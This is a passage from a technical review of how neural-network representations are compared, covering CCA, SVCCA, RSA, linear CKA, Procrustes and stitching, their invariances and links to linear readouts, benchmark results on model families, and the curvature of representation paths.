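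Morcos and colleagues then trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and five with a fixed set of random labels, which a network can only memorise. The early layers were about equally similar within the two groups. In later layers, the networks trained on true labels were much more alike than those trained on random labels. The random-label networks were as different from each other as from the true-label networks. All ten fitted their training labels almost perfectly, so the labelled classes were almost separable at the input to each network's last layer. Networks can reach separability on the training set with very different representations, and a probe tested only on the training images would not distinguish them.

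Wider networks also converged to more similar representations than narrower ones. Across networks of different widths, the correlation between test accuracy and projection-weighted CCA distance (one minus the score) was −0.96. Width probably explains much of this correlation, since wider networks were both more accurate and more similar to each other. In another experiment, 200 networks with the same architecture but different learning rates fell into five clusters based on their CCA distances. Earlier work had found almost the same clusters by measuring how robust the networks were to the removal of units, so the distances are related to how the networks behave.

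### Why CCA fails when units outnumber inputs

CCA gives any two layers a perfect score if they have enough units. Suppose 1,000 images pass through two unrelated layers of 4,096 units each. If the centred activations of each layer span all 999 available dimensions, a weighted sum of either layer's units can produce any centred pattern of values across the images. Both layers can therefore produce the same patterns, and all 999 canonical correlations equal 1. By Cover's theorem, a hyperplane can separate the images in such a wide layer however they are labelled, so finding one is equally uninformative.

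Kornblith and colleagues prove that the problem affects every measure that is invariant to invertible linear maps, if both layers have at least as many units as there are inputs and the inputs' activation vectors are linearly independent. An invertible matrix can then turn either layer's activations into the other's, so an invariant measure must give both layers the same score when each is compared with a third layer.

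The score is already inflated with fewer units. For two unrelated layers whose activations point in random directions, the expected mean squared correlation is p₂/(n − 1), where p₂ is the width of the wider layer and n is the number of images. This is because a random direction in n − 1 dimensions has, on average, that share of its squared length inside a subspace of p₂ dimensions. Two unrelated layers of 500 units would therefore score about 0.5 on 1,000 images. SVCCA reduces the inflation by discarding directions before the comparison, but can't eliminate it if many directions are needed to explain 99% of the variance.

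### RSA and the table of distances

RSA compares two systems without matching their units. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini introduced it in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) because neuroscientists had no agreed way to pair a model's units with recorded neurons or with voxels, the small volumes of tissue that a brain scanner measures. According to *Representational geometry*, a review of the method, finding such a pairing usually requires a separate set of experimental data.

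The method has three steps:

1. Record the activation vectors that each system produces for the same n inputs.
2. For each system, compute the dissimilarity of every pair of inputs and enter it in an n × n table, the representational dissimilarity matrix.
3. Correlate the corresponding entries of the two tables. Each table is symmetric with zeros on its diagonal, so it contributes n(n − 1)/2 entries.

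*Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* used 118 images and computed one 118 × 118 table for each layer of a deep network, one for each brain region measured in a scanner, and one for each millisecond of a magnetic recording of brain activity. Any two of these tables can be compared directly, even though the underlying recordings have different numbers of channels and different physical units.

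RSA is a family of methods. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, describes them by an inner function that fills each table and an outer function that compares the tables. The inner function is commonly the Euclidean distance or one minus the Pearson correlation between two activation vectors. The outer function is often a Pearson correlation or a Spearman correlation, which uses only the rank order of the entries. The choice of correlation for the outer function may matter little. In *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025), a study of brain responses to scenes, the results with the two correlations agreed at 0.99.

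### CKA and its relation to RSA

CKA starts from a table of inner products instead of distances. If X and Y are centred, the n × n matrices XXᵀ and YYᵀ contain the inner product of every pair of inputs in each layer. Linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between these matrices when each is written out as one long vector:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}.$$

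The Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator sums the squared inner products between every unit in one layer and every unit in the other. This sum equals the overlap between the two tables, so comparing how the layers relate their inputs is the same calculation as comparing their units pair by pair. CKA can also use other similarity functions, called kernels, such as one that gives more weight to small distances, but Kornblith and colleagues found that the linear version gave similar results in most of their experiments.

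CKA is also related to CCA. Let u_i be the i-th principal direction of X across the inputs, with variance proportional to λ_i, and let v_j and μ_j be the same quantities for Y. CCA's mean squared canonical correlation adds up the squared overlaps ⟨u_i, v_j⟩² with equal weights, while CKA multiplies each squared overlap by λ_iμ_j before adding, so high-variance directions dominate CKA.

The link with RSA is even closer. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, shows that RSA with squared Euclidean distances gives exactly the same score as linear CKA if the tables are first centred and then compared by their cosine. For inner products K_ij, the squared distance between inputs i and j is

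$$D_{ij}=K_{ii}+K_{jj}-2K_{ij}.$$

Centring a table subtracts the row and column means, so every row and column adds up to zero. K_ii is constant along each row and K_jj along each column, so centring removes both and leaves −2 times the centred table of inner products. The factor of −2 appears in both tables and cancels in the cosine.

Most versions of RSA skip the centring, which can change the result considerably. Suppose one representation places three inputs at −1, 0 and 1 on a line, and another places them at 1, −2 and 1. Their linear CKA is 0. The squared distances are 1, 1 and 4 in the first representation and 9, 9 and 0 in the second, so the cosine similarity between the uncentred tables is 1/3. Williams notes that uncentred RSA can't score lower than this for three points in the plane. Using Pearson correlation instead of cosine similarity gives −1. A reported RSA score is therefore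 hard to interpret without knowing which version produced it.

### What each measure ignores

Rotating or reflecting a layer's activations preserves every inner product and Euclidean distance, so it changes neither CKA nor RSA with Euclidean distances. Adding the same vector to every activation vector also leaves both unchanged, because the shift cancels in the distances and centring removes it from the inner products. Multiplying all activations by one positive number rescales the whole table, and the cosine or correlation cancels the factor. If CKA equals 1, the two centred tables are proportional, so the layers differ only by these changes. The same is true if RSA with Euclidean distances and a cosine equals 1. A Pearson correlation is also unchanged by adding a constant to every distance in the table, and a Spearman correlation is unchanged by anything that preserves the order of the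 distances.

| Measure | Any invertible linear map | Rotation | Overall scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores |
| SVCCA | Ignores only if it keeps the same subspace | Ignores | Ignores |
| Projection-weighted CCA | Detects | Can detect | Ignores |
| RSA, Euclidean distances | Detects | Ignores | Ignores |
| Linear CKA | Detects | Ignores | Ignores |

Rotating a representation can change its projection-weighted CCA score, because the weights sum absolute values over the units and a rotation changes what each unit responds to. A rotation can also change the RSA score when the inner function is one minus the Pearson correlation, because this function subtracts each input's mean activation over the units, and a rotation can change that mean.

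Linear CKA can change even when linear separability does not. Suppose the four-point square from the discussion of convex hulls is centred and enlarged so that class A is at (1,1) and (−1,−1) and class B is at (1,−1) and (−1,1). If the first unit's activations become ten times larger, a line can still produce the same dichotomies, and CCA between the old and new versions is still 1, but linear CKA falls to 0.71. Replacing the first unit with 100 identical copies has the same effect on CKA because it gives the same inner products. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves more generally that rescaling or duplicating features can change linear CKA between representations that are equivalent in a weaker sense.

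Similarity scores can also stay high when linear separability changes. If we add a third unit to the original square, with an activation of ½ for both A points and −½ for both B points, a plane separates the classes, which no line could do before. CCA between the old and new versions is still 1, because it averages over the two directions of the smaller layer. Linear CKA is 0.98, and RSA with Euclidean distances and a Pearson correlation is 1. None of the three scores shows that the classes have become linearly separable. However, *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) shows that CCA and CKA can be interpreted as the average agreement between linear readouts over many tasks.

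### Finding the corresponding layer in another network

To test the measures, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10, starting from different random weights. For every layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another and counted how often it was at the same depth, which is plausibly the right match. They repeated the test on the 12 sublayers of ten transformers trained to translate English into German. The table gives the percentage of correct matches. The transformer results use activations taken just after a normalisation step.

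| Measure | Convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4 | 85.3 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 | 87.8 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9 | 78.2 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 | 85.4 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1 | 88.5 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 78.1 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 78.6 |

Random guessing among the convolutional networks' nine layers before the final output would be right about 11% of the time, so most of the CCA measures did no better than chance. The plain mean did far worse than chance, so its errors were systematic. A bias towards wide layers is a likely cause, because the early layers have thousands of units and the last one before the output has 64. Kornblith and colleagues tried other cut-offs for SVCCA, but none revealed the order of the layers.

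The transformer results support this explanation. Neither problem arises there, because all the layers have the same width and the test used 75,804 tokens, far more than the number of units. CCA worked well, and projection-weighted CCA beat linear CKA by about ten percentage points. CKA's advantage in the convolutional networks is therefore weak evidence that it is better when layers are equally wide and inputs are plentiful. CKA's results also varied more with the exact position in the transformer, from 73.6% to 95.6%.

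CKA can also reveal layers that do nothing useful. When Kornblith and colleagues repeated the layers of a convolutional network until it was eight times as deep, its accuracy fell, and more than half of its layers had representations very similar to the last layer's. The accuracy of linear probes on the same network stopped improving less than halfway through. CKA showed the same plateau as the probes without using labels. But the two don't have to agree. In the tunnels that Masarczyk and colleagues studied, probe accuracy for the training classes stayed level while the geometry of the representations kept changing.

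### Blocks in an RSA table

RSA doesn't need labels, but researchers who have them often sort the table's rows and columns by class. If inputs of the same class have similar activation vectors, the sorted table has square blocks of small distances along the diagonal and larger distances elsewhere. Such blocks suggest that each object manifold is small compared with its distance from the others, which usually makes classes easier to separate.

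Block structure doesn't guarantee linear separability. Suppose class A has nine inputs at 0 on a line and one at 12, and class B has ten inputs at 10. The average distance is 2.4 within A, 0 within B and 9.2 between the classes, so the table has two clear blocks with one odd row and column. But the B points lie between A points, so no threshold on the line can separate the classes. Separability depends on the classes' convex hulls, and a single outlying point can extend a hull without much changing the typical distances that make the blocks visible.

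Classes can also be linearly separable when the table has no blocks. In the square with the third unit, the two points of each class are 2.83 apart, but points from different classes are only 2.24 apart. The classes are separable even though every input is closer to the other class than to its own. By Cover's theorem, even random labels are usually separable in a wide enough layer, so classes can be separable when the table shows no visible pattern.

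In principle, someone who knew the labels could use the complete table of distances to find out whether the classes are linearly separable. Exact Euclidean distances determine the positions of the points up to rotation, reflection and shift, none of which affects separability, so one could reconstruct the points and look for a separating hyperplane. For noisy recordings, *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) notes that a linear decoder shows only one projection of the geometry, while a full table of distances captures the information available in every linear projection, provided that the data have first been transformed to make the noise equal in all directions. Averaging the table into blocks, or reducing two tables to one correlation, discards most of this information.

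Two classifiers could get a high CKA score just because both group their inputs by class. To test this, Kornblith and colleagues computed CKA separately within each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and averaged the results. The scores were similar to those for all images together, so the networks also arranged images of the same class similarly.

### Telling families of models apart

Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Measures*, tested how well four similarity measures distinguish families of vision models. They used 35 models trained on ImageNet and mostly took the representation from the layer before the output. Four of the six families were convolutional networks and vision transformers, each trained with or without labels, and the other two were the hybrid designs ConvNeXt and Swin. An expanded version, *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence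 in Neural Systems* (2026), added linear CKA and the two variants of CCA.

Their main statistic was d-prime (d′), which comes from signal detection theory. It takes the average similarity of models from the same family, subtracts the average similarity of models from different families, and divides by the typical spread of the two sets of scores:

$$d'=\frac{\mu_{\text{within}}-\mu_{\text{between}}}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\sigma^2_{\text{within}}+\sigma^2_{\text{between}}\right)}}.$$

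A value of 0 means a measure doesn't distinguish the families on average, and a value of 1 means the two averages are about one standard deviation apart. By convention, a value above 2 counts as strong discrimination.

| Measure | How it compares two representations | d′ in 2025 | d′ in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | Correlates tables of dissimilarities | 3.95 | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | Compares tables of inner products | – | 3.91 |
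| Soft matching | Pairs individual units, allowing partial matches | 3.59 | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | Finds the best rotation or reflection | 3.03 | 2.96 |
| Linear predictivity | Predicts one representation from the other by regression | 2.02 | 2.09 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | Takes a weighted average of canonical correlations | – | 1.55 |
| SVCCA | Averages correlations after dropping minor directions | – | 1.02 |

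Measures that fit a map from one representation to the other are worse at distinguishing families when the map is more flexible. A flexible map can remove differences in geometry that are characteristic of a family, and CCA ignores every difference that an invertible linear map can remove. However, some of the gaps between measures depend on the statistic used to score them. In the 2025 study, RSA had an AUROC of 0.926 for distinguishing same-family pairs from the rest, while soft matching and Procrustes were almost level at 0.899 and 0.898.

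Wu and colleagues attribute the closeness of RSA and CKA to Williams's equivalence, but the theorem doesn't strictly apply to their version of RSA, which used correlation-based dissimilarities and didn't centre the tables. They also tested the measures on brain scans of four people who had viewed the same 1,000 images, to see whether each measure could distinguish regions of the visual cortex. They left out both variants of CCA because the large number of voxels relative to images inflated the scores. RSA and the other measures that preserve geometry again did better than the flexible maps.

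Combining the measures gave a d′ of 12.42 for the vision models. The method links each model to its nearest neighbours under each measure and repeatedly spreads similarity along these links. This sharpens clusters whatever their origin, which probably explains part of the increase. The groups in the combined scores also didn't fully match the model families. Convolutional networks and transformers trained without labels were closer to each other than to models of their own architecture trained with labels.

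The last result exposes a weakness of the test, which assumes that models from the same family should be more alike than models from different ones. Wu and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that models from different families may converge on similar representations, and a measure that correctly detected this would get a lower d′. A measure with a low d′ may also still be informative about separability. The models trained with labels all learned the same 1,000 classes and use a linear readout from the layer the study examined, so they must share much of the information that this readout needs. SVCCA may score lowest partly because it responds to this shared information and ignores much of the geometry that differs between families.

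## Do similar representations support the same readouts?

Two representations with a high similarity score support similar linear readouts on average, but their readouts for one particular labelling can still differ completely. Harvey and colleagues proved that linear CKA and one version of CCA equal the agreement between the best linear readouts of two layers, averaged over random targets. The two measures differ only in how they penalise the readout.

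### Deriving CKA and CCA from linear readouts

Suppose M inputs pass through two layers with centred activation matrices X and Y. A target z assigns a number to each input, such as +1 to every cat and −1 to every dog. A linear readout gives the first layer's units weights w and outputs Xw, one number per input. Harvey and colleagues choose the weights that maximise

$$\frac1M z^{\top}Xw-\frac12\,w^{\top}G(X)\,w,\qquad G(X)=aC_X+bI,$$

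where C_X = XᵀX/M is the covariance matrix of the units. The first term is large when the readout lines up with the target. In the second, the constant a penalises large outputs and b penalises large weights. With a = 1 and b > 0, this is ridge regression, which is least-squares fitting with a penalty on the weights.

The derivation takes four steps:

1. Setting the gradient to zero gives the best weights, w* = G(X)⁻¹Xᵀz/M.
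2. The first layer's readout is therefore Xw* = K_X z, where K_X = XG(X)⁻¹Xᵀ/M. The second layer's readout is K_Y z, where K_Y is the same expression in Y.
3. The agreement between the two readouts is their inner product, zᵀK_XK_Y z.
4. If the target's values are random and uncorrelated, with variance one, the average agreement is the trace Tr(K_XK_Y).

Dividing by the geometric mean of each layer's average agreement with itself puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1:

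$$\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(K_XK_Y)}{\lVert K_X\rVert_F\,\lVert K_Y\rVert_F}.$$

If the penalty falls only on the weights, K_X is proportional to XXᵀ and this ratio is linear CKA. If it falls only on the outputs, K_X depends only on which patterns the layer's weighted sums can produce. The ratio is then the mean squared canonical correlation, provided that the layers have the same width. Two less common measures fit the same scheme without the normalisation:

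| Measure | Output penalty a | Weight penalty b | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0 | Any positive constant | Normalised agreement |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 1 | 0 | Normalised agreement |
| GULP | 1 | λ > 0 | Average distance between readouts |
| Effective number of shared dimensions | 0 | Tr(C_X²)/Tr(C_X) | Unnormalised agreement |

Labels of +1 and −1 assigned by independent coin flips meet the condition in step 4, so CKA and CCA average over all 2^M dichotomies of the M inputs. But they compare the outputs of two regressions, and those outputs can agree even if neither regression separates the inputs labeled +1 from those labeled −1.

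High-variance directions dominate CKA but not CCA because a low-variance direction needs large weights to affect the output, and only CKA penalises large weights. When the two sides of a dichotomy are equally large, CKA's weights point from one side's mean to the other's. CCA's weights are those of ordinary least squares. A drawback of having no weight penalty is instability. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) notes that CCA is sensitive to small perturbations when a layer's variance differs greatly between directions.

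### When the average hides a disagreement

Readouts from two representations can agree closely on average but differ on the labelling that matters, as in the earlier comparison between the four-point square and its version with a third unit. The first two units have activations of 1 or −1, and the third has ½ for class A and −½ for class B. Four points can be split into two pairs in three ways. The two representations give identical readouts for the splits by the first unit and by the second. For the split into A and B, the best readout from the square is zero at every point, while the best readout from the three-unit version has the right sign at every point.

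Linear CKA is still 0.98 because the third unit has only a quarter of the variance of each of the others. CCA weights the three splits equally, so it falls to 0.82 with the normalisation above. However, the mean of the smaller layer's two canonical correlations is 1.

This gap between the average and a single labelling can grow with the number of inputs. The average squared difference between the two readouts is

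$$D^2=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert Xw^*-Yv^*\rVert^2=\lVert K_X-K_Y\rVert_F^2,$$

where v* are the best weights for the second layer. For any one labelling of M inputs as +1 and −1, the squared difference can be up to M times this average. It reaches that limit when K_X and K_Y differ only along that labelling, as they do for the square, where the difference on A and B is four times the average. With 10,000 images, it could be 10,000 times the average.

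Class labels are also very different from typical random labels, because similar inputs usually share a class. To reflect this, Harvey and colleagues suggest measuring agreement on a fixed target or averaging it over targets that vary smoothly from input to input. They also derive the lowest agreement over all targets of a given length. This is less useful when there are more inputs than units, because some targets are then uncorrelated with every unit, so the lowest agreement can't exceed zero.

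### The bound from Procrustes distance

The Procrustes distance P between two representations is the Euclidean distance that remains after the best rotation or reflection of one onto the other. Harvey and colleagues apply it to activations that they first transform with the penalty matrix, multiplying X by G(X)^(−1/2)/√M and treating Y in the same way. If K_X and K_Y each have a trace of 1, then

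$$\frac{P^4}{R}\;\le\;D^2\;\le\;\frac{4P^2-P^4}{R}.$$

Here R is the participation ratio of K_X − K_Y, which is the square of the sum of its absolute eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. It measures how many dimensions the two tables differ in. With these traces, R is at least 2 unless the tables are identical.

The right-hand inequality means that a small Procrustes distance guarantees a small average difference between readouts. For example, if P² is 0.1, out of a possible 2, then D² is at most 0.195. How tightly a small D² limits P² depends on R. If D² is 0.01 and R is 2, P² can be at most 0.14, but if R is 100, P² can be as large as 1. Two representations can therefore differ considerably in shape while their readouts differ little on average, if the difference is spread over many dimensions. This is partly because D² can't exceed 4/R, so it must be small when R is large.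 The relevant dimensionality is that of the difference between the two tables, so it isn't enough for each representation to be low-dimensional by itself.

### Usable information and stitching

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) instead starts from what a given family of predictors can extract. It defines a representation's usable information about a label as how much the family's lowest achievable cross-entropy loss falls when its predictors can use the representation. If the family is linear, the loss of a linear probe estimates this quantity.

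Almudévar and Ortega call two representations functionally similar for a task if both support it equally well. To test this, they use stitching, in which a trained map feeds one network's layer into the remaining layers of another network. The score is the stitched network's accuracy divided by the second network's original accuracy. Stitching often works in only one direction. A layer's input can always replace its output, because the layer itself is the required map, but the output may have lost information that no map can restore. They therefore take the lower of the two directions' scores.

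They measure representational similarity by the share of one layer's variance that a map from the allowed family can reconstruct from the other layer, again taking the lower of the two directions. They prove that perfect reconstruction implies functional similarity for every task that is a deterministic function of the input, provided that applying two maps from the family in sequence gives another map in the family. In the linear case, this is because a linear map from the first layer to the second, followed by a linear readout of the second, is itself a linear readout of the first.

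The proof doesn't extend to nearly perfect reconstruction. If the third unit in the square example has activations of 0.1 and −0.1, the original two units reconstruct 99.5% of the variance of all three. But A and B are still linearly separable only when the third unit is included.

In trained networks, high reconstruction scores were a better guide than this example suggests. Almudévar and Ortega compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers. As the reconstruction score approached 1, the probability that stitching kept more than 95% of the original accuracy also approached 1. This is probably because much of the variance in a classifier's representations lies along the directions that distinguish its classes. Stitching also often worked when the reconstruction score was low, since two layers can share the information a task needs and differ in everything else. On CIFAR-100, layers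 were almost always at least as functionally similar for 20 broad categories as for the 100 specific classes within them.

Almudévar and Ortega also compared the standard similarity measures with how well one representation can be reconstructed from another by a rotation and an overall rescaling. In fully connected networks, the fit had an R² of 0.937 for CKA, 0.912 for RSA and 0.650 for SVCCA. They left convolutional networks out of this comparison and did not test transformers at all.

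### Similar outputs with different readouts

Networks that give nearly the same answers can still support very different readouts. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2026) studies this for the last representation before the output. The network maps an input x to an m-dimensional vector f(x) and has a vector g(y) for each label y. The logit for y is the inner product of f(x) and g(y), and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The paper assumes that there are more labels than dimensions, that the input vectors span the whole space, and that the label vectors also span it after subtracting one of them from the others. Language models with large vocabularies usually have enough labels, but image classifiers with few classes may not.

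Under these assumptions, two networks that give exactly the same probabilities for every input have last-layer representations related by an invertible linear map, so the same dichotomies are linearly separable in both. Networks never match exactly in practice, so we also need to know which kind of near-match is enough.

The usual measure of mismatch, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, isn't enough. Earlier work by some of the same researchers constructed pairs of networks with arbitrarily small KL divergence whose representations were far from linearly related. KL divergence barely registers changes to labels with a probability near zero, even though these changes can require large movements in the representation. Nielsen and colleagues instead use the logit distance d, where d² is the average squared distance between the two networks' vectors of centred logits. They prove that the mean canonical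 correlation between the representations satisfies

$$m_{\mathrm{CCA}}\;\ge\;1-\frac{d^2}{m\,\mu_m},$$

where μ_m is the variance of the first network's logits in the weakest of their m directions. The guarantee is therefore weak if the logits hardly vary in one of these directions.

If every label always has a probability of at least τ, the squared logit distance d² is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. When τ is 0.0001, this factor is about 3.4 million, so even a KL divergence of 0.001 only guarantees that d² is below about 3,400.

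A second bound applies to individual readouts instead of an average. Suppose a linear probe on the first network exactly recovers the probabilities of a concept such as the colour of a bird's crest. The best linear probe on the second network then has a KL error of at most ½‖A‖²d². The matrix A expresses the first probe's weights as combinations of the label vectors g(y), and ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. A small logit distance d therefore preserves every concept that a probe can read without large coefficients on the label vectors.

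Nielsen and colleagues tested the theory with distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. They used synthetic images of 33 kinds of bird, each with one of 33 attribute values, and trained the teacher on both the kinds and the attributes. All the networks had a last representation of ten dimensions. The table gives averages over five teachers with five students each:

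| Network | Accuracy on bird kinds | Probe accuracy on attributes | Mean CCA with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student minimising KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student minimising absolute logit differences | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Student minimising squared logit differences | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The KL students classified birds slightly better than their teachers, but probes for the attributes did little better than the chance level of 0.03. The other students kept most of the attribute information, but their probes were still 17 to 20 percentage points less accurate than the teacher's. Their mean CCA was 0.99, so a nearly perfect average again failed to reflect a loss on a particular readout.

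The effect was smaller on CIFAR-100, where matching logits raised mean CCA from 0.52 to about 0.77. Nielsen and colleagues have not tested language models, and they point out that a student trained to match the teacher's logits for very unlikely labels may also learn the teacher's noise.

### Similar readouts from differently organised units

Conversely, two layers can arrange their inputs almost identically but distribute the encoding differently across their units. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained small convolutional networks on MNIST digits. Half of the networks had an additional loss that made the response profiles of units that responded most strongly to the same digit more similar, so that the units formed groups specialized for particular digits. Accuracy was about 98.5% with or without this loss.

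They compared the 800 units before the output layer, using 20 random starting points per condition. Measured against the ordinary networks, the scores were:

| Measure | Ordinary networks | Networks with clustered units |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| Linear CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Gromov–Wasserstein similarity of units | 0.958 | 0.502 |

None of the differences in the first three rows is statistically significant. The last measure treats each unit as a point positioned by its responses, and compares distances between units instead of between inputs. It shows that the additional loss did reorganise the layer.

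CKA and RSA with Euclidean distances ignore rotations, which can turn specialised units into units with mixed responses. This is appropriate for questions about linear separability, because a rotation leaves the best readout unchanged under any of the penalties in Harvey and colleagues' scheme. It becomes a problem only when someone takes a high score as evidence that two networks compute their answers in the same way. Bertram and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work had linked these measures to readouts, and they present the controlled experiment as their contribution.

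The evidence that the two groups of networks behave differently is weaker. On strongly blurred digits, mean accuracy was 31.8% for the ordinary networks and 28.2% for the clustered ones. This difference was significant, but not at any single level of blur. The additional loss also sharpened the units' responses, so the grouping itself may not be the cause of the lower accuracy. RSA and CKA weren't completely insensitive either, falling to 0.897 and 0.936 when Bertram and colleagues made the loss five times stronger.

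### How well similarity scores track performance

*ReSi* tests 24 similarity measures on 14 architectures and seven data sets of images, text and graphs. Two of its six tests check whether networks with more similar last hidden layers also have more similar accuracy or outputs. For each architecture and data set, the researchers trained ten networks that differed only in their random seed. For the first test, they computed the rank correlation between similarity and the difference in accuracy across the 45 pairs of networks. The second test replaces the difference in accuracy with the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the networks' predicted probabilities on individual inputs.

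The table shows three of the networks: GraphSAGE, which classifies nodes in a graph of Flickr images; BERT, which classifies the sentiment of film reviews; and ResNet-18, which classifies photographs. A positive value means that more similar networks perform more similarly.

| Measure | Accuracy: GraphSAGE | Accuracy: BERT | Accuracy: ResNet-18 | Outputs: GraphSAGE | Outputs: BERT | Outputs: ResNet-18 |
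|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | −0.05 | −0.33 | −0.02 | 0.38 | −0.32 | 0.13 |
| SVCCA | 0.01 | −0.08 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| RSA | 0.32 | −0.23 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Linear CKA | 0.27 | −0.06 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Procrustes | 0.28 | −0.14 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Shared nearest neighbours (Jaccard) | 0.28 | 0.17 | −0.11 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

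Most similarity measures track networks' outputs better than they track accuracy. This is expected because two networks can make the same number of mistakes on different inputs. Networks that differ only in their seed also tend to have similar accuracies, which leaves little variation for a similarity score to track. No measure did well everywhere. Over all six tests, CKA ranked first for language but eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs.

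The remaining tests check whether a measure can detect known differences between networks, and these results also vary by domain. One test used networks trained on labels that were randomised to different degrees. CKA separated the groups of ResNet-18 networks perfectly, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 1.00, but scored only 0.59 for BERT.

CKA's correlation with accuracy varies between models even within one domain. *From Layers to Networks* (Khandait and Gerken, 2026) reports correlations of 0.36 for ResNet-18, 0.16 for ResNet-101, 0.03 for VGG-11 and −0.20 for VGG-19, all on the same photographs. For two language models on the film reviews, the correlation was −0.06 for BERT and 0.48 for the larger SmolLM2.

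They argue that comparing only one layer is part of the problem. Their alternative turns each layer's table of similarities into the transition probabilities of a random walk among the inputs, multiplies these tables across several layers, and applies CKA to the products. The correlation with accuracy rose to 0.43 for BERT and 0.58 for SmolLM2, but fell to 0.17 for ResNet-18. Layers spread through the network worked best in the accuracy test, while the deepest layers worked best in the output test. Being able to choose the layers may account for some of the improvement over measures that use only the last one.

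## What do curvature and geodesics show?

Curvature measures how sharply a path or surface bends in a layer's activation space, and a geodesic is a shortest path between two points. In trained image classifiers, curvature often rises with depth. DiCarlo and Cox described untangling as the flattening of crumpled surfaces, which suggests that curvature would instead fall as classes become easier to separate.

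### Angles along a path

Suppose a layer turns the frames of a short video into the points x₀, x₁ and so on, and let v_t = x_t − x_{t−1} be the step that leads to frame t. The discrete curvature at frame t is the angle between the step into the frame and the step out of it:

$$\theta_t=\arccos\frac{v_t\cdot v_{t+1}}{\lVert v_t\rVert\,\lVert v_{t+1}\rVert}.$$

The curvature of the whole video is the average of these angles. A straight path has a curvature of 0°, and one that makes a right-angle turn at every frame has a curvature of 90°. Independent random points in a high-dimensional space give about 120°, because each step partly reverses the one before. A large value can therefore come from noise as well as from a smooth bend.

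Mathematicians define the curvature of a smooth curve at a point as 1/R, where R is the radius of the circle that best fits the curve there. Enlarging a curve tenfold divides 1/R by ten but leaves the angles between successive steps unchanged. Sampling a circle twice as densely halves those angles but leaves 1/R unchanged. Results that use one definition may therefore not hold under the other.

"Geodesic" also has two uses in this field. In *Deep Networks as Paths on the Manifold of Neural Representations*, Lange, Kwok and colleagues (2023) distinguish the distance between two inputs within one layer from the distance between two whole layers. A geodesic can likewise run from one image to another within a single representation, or from one representation to another, in which case each point on it stands for a complete arrangement of the inputs.

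### When a straight path helps

If two classes each lie on a straight segment and the segments do not meet, a hyperplane separates them, however long the segments are, because a straight segment is its own convex hull. Classes on curved paths that do not meet may not be linearly separable, as the two linked rings show.

This guarantee covers only one class against one other. If three classes lie on parallel segments in a plane, no line separates the middle class from the other two. A class also might not form a single path. Suppose class A is the segment from (−10,0) to (10,0) and class B is the two points (5,1) and (5,−1). The segment joining the two B points crosses A, so the classes are not linearly separable. If A is instead a semicircle of radius ½ around the origin, the vertical line at x = 2 separates them. The long straight class is therefore harder to separate than the small curved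 one, even though its discrete curvature is 0°, compared with 30° for seven evenly spaced points on the semicircle.

Shrinking every class to a tenth of its size around its own centre does not change the angles, but it can separate convex hulls that overlapped.

Straightening a path also reduces the number of ways a hyperplane can divide the points on it. By Cover's count, if eleven frames lie on a straight line, a hyperplane can separate only 22 of their 2,048 possible two-class labellings, because the label can change at most once along the line. If the path bends through ten dimensions and the frames are in general position, a hyperplane can separate all 2,048. The reduction doesn't matter when every frame shows the same object and so has the same class label, but it does when a readout has to pick out particular moments.

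### How random networks bend a circle

In *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) worked out how an untrained network transforms a simple curve. They sent a circle through wide networks with random weights and tanh activations, and checked their theory against simulated networks with 1,000 units per layer.

Two numbers govern the result. The first, χ₁, is the factor by which a layer multiplies the squared distance between nearby points. The second, χ₂, depends on how strongly the activation function itself bends. If κ_l is the curvature at layer l, rescaled for the layer's width, then

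$$\kappa_l^2=\frac{\kappa_{l-1}^2}{\chi_1}+\frac{3\chi_2}{\chi_1^2}.$$

The first term describes how stretching flattens the curve, and the second describes the new bending that each layer adds. When χ₁ is above 1, which happens with large enough weights, the two effects balance and κ² settles at 3χ₂/(χ₁(χ₁ − 1)). The curve's length still grows by a factor of √χ₁ per layer, so with χ₁ = 2, ten layers make it 32 times as long. Since the curvature stays constant, the total turning also grows exponentially with depth. When χ₁ is below 1, nearby points converge and the curve contracts.

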